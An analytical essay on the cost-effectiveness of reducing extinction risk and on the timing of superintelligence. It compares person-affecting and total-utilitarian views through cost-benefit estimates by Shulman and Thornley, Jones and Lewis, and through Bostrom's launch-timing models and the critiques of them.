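Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it averts eight million expected deaths, at $1,250 each. For a given budget and population, the cost per death averted depends entirely on how much the programme reduces the risk.

| Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
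|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | $125 |
| 0.1 | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $125,000 |

*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets save a life for about $5,000. The programme would save lives at the same cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points. Nobody could check afterwards whether it had, because humanity would probably have survived anyway.

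Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a first rough estimate of what prevention is worth to people who already exist. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so immediate extinction would have taken 247 billion years of life from them. He assumed that the risk of extinction this century was 1%, spread evenly over the years, and that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk. These figures give about $4,000 per year of life saved. His model, which also allows for uncertainty, gives an average of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

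The best global health charities are much cheaper. If a child saved by a bednet lives another 60 years, each extra year of life costs about $80. But Lewis thinks his figure compares well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare.

He deliberately estimated the value of a single year's spending. Someone who counts only people alive today should value the same programme less in ten years, when some of those people will have died, and would care very little about a catastrophe a century away. A person who also counts future people who will exist whatever we do would still object to a bomb set to explode in 1,000 years.

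If only present lives count, prevention is proportionately more valuable when the risk is higher, unlike in Thorstad's simple model. Ord estimates the risk at one in six, about 17 times Lewis's 1%. If all of Ord's estimate were risk of extinction, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the cost would fall to about $550 per year of life.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis

Governments already have methods for deciding how much to spend on saving lives, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

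Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Ord's estimates imply at least a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next 100 years from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, or about 1.85% over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in one this decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
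2. For less than $400 billion, the US government could fund ten years of measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research.
3. These measures would reduce the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

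About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2025. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight.

The third step is the least certain. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. But they chose cautious numbers throughout, and they think one in 200 is more likely. With that figure, the Department of Transportation's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

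Their argument about pandemics relies less on guesswork, because it doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

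In an online discussion of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Ord agreed that concern for people alive today could justify substantial spending, but doubted that the figures justified this much. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government uses a value of life about a fifth as high. The benefit to Britain of funding the same package would therefore be about one twenty-fifth as large, or $26 billion on the cautious assumptions and about $320 billion on the favourable ones. Both figures are less than the cost.

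Ord also objected that cost-benefit analysis should test each part of the package separately. If the whole package only just passes, some parts probably fail. Thornley agreed that this was important, but thought each measure would plausibly pass on more realistic assumptions. He also suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they are in everyone's interest.

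### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

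How much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In his main case, where the risk is 1%, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1%, it buys only about 30 cents' worth, so a person who cares only about present lives should spend nothing. When Jones gave some weight to a future population the same size as today's, the average best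 level of spending rose to 18.4% of GDP.

Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones thought the country should spend far more than it does now, but could not say exactly how much.

### Is it the best use of money?

A programme can be worth its cost without being the best way to save lives. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion. If it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that would kill five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would avert five million expected deaths worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it reduced the risk by 0.5 points, the cost would be $16,000 each. That could be excellent value for the US government, which routinely spends millions of dollars to save an American life, but a donor who cared equally about everyone alive would save more lives per dollar by buying bednets.

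In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) argues on similar grounds that people who put existential risk first may need to give some weight to future generations. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours broadly agreed in the comments on the post. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. He thought the first such reduction might be possible for $10 billion, but the next might cost $100 billion or more. Once the world had spent tens of billions, a donor who ignored future people could easily conclude that malaria charities were the better choice.

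Some estimates are far less favourable. A calculation in the same discussion assumes that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. If that risk is 3%, as Ord estimates for engineered pandemics, the spending would lower it by 0.03 percentage points, and each life saved would cost $104,167.

### Refuges and nuclear war

Refuges show most clearly how much the case for prevention can depend on future generations. Suppose refuges would keep 10,000 people alive if everyone else died, and the chance of such a catastrophe this decade is one in 1,000. They would then save ten lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley suggest that $1.65 billion a year would pay for extensive refuges. Over ten years, they would cost $1.65 billion per expected life saved, about 140 times the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life.

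If the survivors have a 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation, and rebuilding would lead to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, the same refuge saves five trillion future lives in expectation, at a cost of a third of a cent each. People who value humanity for its own sake, or want it to finish its projects, also have a reason to build the refuge. An equivalence theorist would regard it as a very expensive way to save ten people.

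The two approaches can also lead to different priorities on nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but he puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, compared with 3% for engineered pandemics. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion people, a 5% chance of one means 250 million expected deaths, about the same as a 3% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. But the existential risk from the pandemic would be 30 times as high. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a government concerned mainly with the long-term future to move some money from nuclear risks to pandemics and AI. They add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes, which makes the difference smaller.

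### A likely disaster or an unlikely extinction?

Suppose a government can prevent only one of two disasters. The first has a 20% chance of happening and would kill 10% of the world's population. The second has a 1% chance and would kill everyone. The table uses Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

| | 20% chance that 10% die | 1% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 160 million | 80 million |
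| Future lives lost, if the population recovers | Few | 10¹⁴ |
| Future lives lost, if the population stays 10% smaller | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |

If only deaths count, the government should prevent the first disaster. If the population would recover, the total view overwhelmingly favours preventing the second. If it would never recover, both approaches favour preventing the first.

Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view for the sake of argument, but show that recovery is far from certain in standard economic models. If family size depends on cultural norms, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, so a population that loses 10% of its people stays 10% smaller. If natural resources limit the population, each survivor has more to live on, so they have larger families and make up the loss. A third model adds that a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more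 income when they take time off to raise children. With the numbers Alexandrie and Eden chose, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. They treat this only as an example of what could happen.

Their result is clearer if a disaster destroys factories and other capital in the same proportion as people. Wages then stay the same, and in these models people's decisions about having children don't change either, so the loss of population is permanent. A war that kills half of humanity could then be half as bad as extinction, even on the total view.

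Governments rarely face such a simple choice. One objection, given in a summary of Alexandrie and Eden's chapter, is that a single programme may reduce the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics. The two approaches will often support the same programme, but they may support different levels of spending on it.

### Should advocates argue from present lives?

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander (2022) prefers to start with the danger to people alive today. Critics can then focus on whether we are likely to die soon, rather than on whether anyone can predict how our actions will affect the year 30,000. According to the newsletter Future Matters, he worries that longtermism may be a worse brand than existential risk, though not necessarily a worse philosophy.

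Lifland thinks this approach can be "intellectually dishonest to some extent" if it implies that caring about present people is enough to make existential risk the top priority. He is most concerned about people advocates want to recruit to work on the problem, since they need sound reasons for their choice. He is less sure about donors, and less sure still about policymakers. The approach seems more honest to him if advocates also say clearly that they think extinction is especially bad.

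In reply, Alexander doubted that such rough calculations could settle anyone's priorities. But he said his own longtermism rested on the idea that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland wanted advocates to mention this kind of reason. As a compromise, Todd suggested opening with the danger to people alive today and bringing in future generations a little later.

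Shulman and Thornley go further and recommend that longtermists commit, both privately and publicly, to cost-benefit analysis in politics. They worry that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future people would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. Voters who suspected that longtermists secretly wanted this might reject even policies that would benefit everyone.

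Advocates could still try to persuade people to care more about the future. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would cover the $1.65 billion a year for refuges. The US Department of Justice has set a precedent for counting such moral concerns by considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley are hopeful partly because Schubert's prompt about the future changed many people's answers. But people who agree that extinction is uniquely bad may not agree to pay for refuges, and the interventions in Coleman's studies hardly changed how people wanted to divide resources.

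Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because it would already include the best measures and each additional measure achieves less. In one of their examples, engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk, and either safer research or better monitoring would halve it. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. But on the total view, that quarter of a point would be worth 25 trillion lives if 10¹⁶ were at stake, so a longtermist who accepts the cost-benefit policy may be giving up a great deal.

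Ord denied that it is undemocratic to appeal to future generations. He argued that we admire leaders who persuade the public to accept new moral ideas, as those who worked to end slavery did. He also thought that concern for the future could motivate voters and politicians who find cost-benefit analysis boring or even repellent. He added that longtermists can limit the sacrifices they ask of people, just as those who care equally about foreigners can. Thornley replied that he and Shulman did not object to making such arguments. They objected to governments imposing costs far beyond what people were willing to pay, and he thought Ord's other reasons for concern gave governments little guidance on where to stop.

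Advocates can honestly use different reasons for different claims. An argument that the US government should spend more on pandemic prevention is no weaker because the person making it cares mainly about the distant future. But it would be misleading for that person to tell a donor that reducing existential risk is a better use of money than bednets, counting only present lives, if they believed it was better only because of future lives. Anyone who wants the government to build a refuge will have to appeal to future lives, because saving ten present lives in expectation would not justify the cost.

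## Does the framing favour faster or slower development of superintelligence?

Concern for people alive today can justify spending heavily on their safety, but nearly all of them will be dead within a century even without a catastrophe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might kill them all, but it might also find cures for ageing and disease in time to save many of them. Whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130 matters a great deal to someone who is 70 now, but hardly matters for the long-run future so long as it arrives safely.

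### Ten million years of delay

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom began with an argument that seems to favour speed. He estimated how many people our local supercluster could hold, and calculated that over ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling it, or about 10²⁹ if simulated minds count. On these figures, hardly any charity could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second.

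He drew the opposite conclusion, because a catastrophe would lose all of those lives rather than a few seconds' worth. Galaxies last for billions of years, but we could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

It is easy to reconstruct this figure. Suppose a civilisation that settled space would produce the same value every year until some fixed date *T* years from now, and that our chance of getting there is *p*. If a delay of *d* years raises that chance by one percentage point, the expected number of good years changes from *pT* to (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*). The delay is worthwhile as long as

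*d* < 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is one billion years and *p* is 99%, the limit is 10 million years. A longer future or a lower chance of success raises the limit.

The conclusion depends on *T* being enormous. In Thorstad's simple model, a risk of 20% per century reduces the expected future to four centuries. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of only about four years.

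Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should always choose safety over speed, while person-affecting utilitarians have to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age just before a medical breakthrough that might halt ageing. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people now alive would live long enough, through such a breakthrough, to benefit from settling space. Either kind of death could therefore deprive them of far more than the 40 years they would have had without the breakthrough. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of online reading notes on his 2014 book, makes a similar point, "The person affecting perspective favors speed".

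### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this balance in detail, counting only the interests of people who already exist. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

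Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill them.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

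(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 97%. If success would give people only 20 extra years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the threshold falls to 33%. Better lives raise it again. If those 60 years were twice as good as life now, for example, it would be 67%.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all at about 50%. At that level of risk, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy only if success would give people more than 80 years. Someone who accepts Irving's estimate and cares only about existing people has to judge whether superintelligence would cure ageing or merely improve medicine.

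### How long to wait

In practice, we could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom assumes that people face a constant risk of death *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe falls by the same proportion *g* every year. While we wait, some people die and miss the long lives they could have had, but the launch becomes safer for everyone else. The balance tips towards launching once the risk has fallen to

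(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

The table shows this level and how long it takes to reach it from three starting points.

| Annual fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% or less | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 31.4 years |
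| 10% | 19% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The longest waits come when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting, and if it progresses very fast, the wait is soon over.

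Suppose that launching superintelligence today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that this risk falls by 10% a year. Launching immediately would give the average person alive today 700 more years in expectation. Waiting 9.4 years would raise this to about 910, even with a remaining risk of 19%. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 2%, but more than half of the people now alive would die in the meantime, and the average would be about 670 years, which is less than from launching immediately.

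On the total view, the extra wait is clearly worthwhile. It lasts about 20 years and lowers the risk by more than 16 percentage points, a reduction that would justify a delay of over 160 million years by the 2003 reasoning.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

In the basic model, a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much to a person as next year. Bostrom also tries a pure time preference of 3% a year, which makes another 1,400 years of life worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk then drops from 97% to 44%, so at Irving's 50% it would be better never to launch.

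Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he allows for each extra year being worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. With the degree of caution he takes from health economics research, people would accept the toss only if winning multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.6. The table adds these changes one at a time.

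| Assumptions | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

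Bostrom concludes that these refinements don't overturn his basic result, which is fair when safety improves quickly but less so when it improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

Discounting can also favour speed if life after launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants that improvement to start soon. With a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year and life twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. If life after launch would be longer but no better, an impatient person has less reason to risk the present for years in the distant future.

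However good life might become, there is a limit to how much risk is worth taking right away. At 3% discounting and 10% annual progress, launching immediately is best only if the risk is below about 34%. Above that, waiting is better even if the outcome would be infinitely good, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it.

### Who should want to wait?

The best time to launch superintelligence depends on a person's age and health. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about 13 years. Someone with eight years left should want to launch now.

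Bostrom points out that the poor and unhappy also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. He thinks this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch because the old, sick and poor would count for more. He notes that people in poor countries, though younger on average, still have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

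A person might object that people have had their share of life by about 70. On that view, the young have a stronger claim to more years, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom suspects that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

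People care about their families as well as themselves. A grandmother might accept a later launch of superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom also divides the wait into two phases, because a superintelligence must be built before it can be launched. In the first, researchers study weaker systems and guess what will matter later. In the second, they have a system capable of superintelligence but have not fully deployed it. He expects safety work to speed up sharply when the second phase begins, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again soon afterwards, once the easiest problems are solved.

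In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during the first phase, which lasts five years. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then 5% a year again. The best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough to include the two fast periods, and it lowers the risk to about 20%.

If developers could also shorten the first phase, it would be best to skip it, build the system at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning we should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before deploying it.

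Besides the focus on existing people, this conclusion assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists and that developers then pause. If they hurried through the first phase and skipped the pause, they would launch at the full 50% risk. On the total view, saving five years could not justify even the six extra percentage points of risk that remain if they do pause.

Bostrom also models the use of tests, which riskier systems are more likely to fail. Instead of fixing a launch date, developers continue or stop depending on the results. In the five-year scenario, if they start out unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. That benefit depends on developers' willingness to act on a failed test.

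He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might be less willing to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries. Better computer chips might also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended. He thinks it would be relatively safe for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but such leads last only a few months.

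### One forecast, four answers

The next table keeps the forecast the same, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year indefinitely. Only the moral view and the expected benefits or background dangers change.

| Whose good counts | Other assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Success gives them 1,400 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People alive now | Success gives them 60 years | 19.5 years | 6.4% |
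| All future generations | Other dangers could end humanity, at 0.1% a year until launch | 38 years | 0.9% |
| All future generations | No other dangers, and a billion-year future | 169 years | About 1 in 100 million |

The exact waits are not reliable, since safety research will not improve at a steady rate for 169 years. But the comparison shows that the best wait depends heavily on the moral view. In the second row, existing people have much less to gain from superintelligence, yet the best wait is still only about half as long as in the third.

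The third row uses the same reasoning as Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). If superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, waiting leaves us exposed to them for longer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that year's chance of some other catastrophe, so an impersonal view does not always favour a very long delay. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that people who value their own survival would accept even more.

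The last two rows also assume that an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, which would be false if the machines that replaced us lived well.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That might be hard to get, given how many Americans favour a ban on AI smarter than humans.

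In the comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, arguing that the paper's comparison with surgery left out the patient's preferences and let a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful for AI too, whoever ought to decide.

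This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address Häggström's objection. A surgeon is not allowed to operate on a competent patient who refuses, but a company that launched superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused.

### What people want besides longer lives

Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that they do, but answered that concern for parents pushes in the opposite direction from concern for children, that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. He had planned to include that analysis but left it out because the paper was already long.

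The best delay depends on how much people value humanity's survival. Suppose each person values it as much as 1,400 more years of their own life. In the basic model, with a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 17 years. If they value it ten times as much, the best delay is about 39 years, close to the result when the model counts all future generations and includes other dangers. A person can therefore reject the total view and still want a long delay. Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

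One forum commenter thought a purely person-affecting analysis was obviously the wrong basis for public decisions, because by that standard every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The commenter accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. That seems right, and Bostrom's reply supports giving future people less weight but not ignoring them.

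Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model counts only the expected share of people who die. By that measure, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, even though survivors in the second case could continue humanity. The model therefore leaves out Parfit's distinction between the two wars. Most people would also be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model only estimates the effect on life expectancy and doesn't determine which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

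### The medical assumptions

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would benefit everyone. If only half of humanity received the treatments, average life expectancy would still be 720 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. But people who expected to be left out would face the same risk without expecting to live any longer.

He also assumes that death is the worst thing that could happen to people at launch. Someone who fears that a dictator or hostile AI would keep people alive in misery should want more safety than his tables suggest.

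Several readers asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance that ordinary medical research would extend life without superintelligence. He doesn't say how likely this is, but he does consider how it would affect the best length of pause. In a scenario where the system already exists and its risk is 50%, a fall in mortality to 1/1,400 a year would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, the best pause would be 14.9 years. When a reader suggested cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later), he agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

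### How people might use the paper

Bostrom told commenters that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct or the one he would endorse overall. He thought it could be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implies. In the paper, he also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status, and says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

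Häggström calls the paper's explicit restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers might draw, and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis before the impersonal one. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

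Similar arguments have since appeared without the restriction. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026) writes in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Wolajacy also argues that a pause would frighten investors away and that progress would be hard to restart.

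A pause that never ended would be bad on the total view too, since Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. If a pause cut the risk from AI from 20% to 15% but had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 80% to 76.5%. A pause that reliably ended after 50 years would take away almost none of the long-run future's value, but in Bostrom's basic model over 70% of the people now alive would die before it ended.
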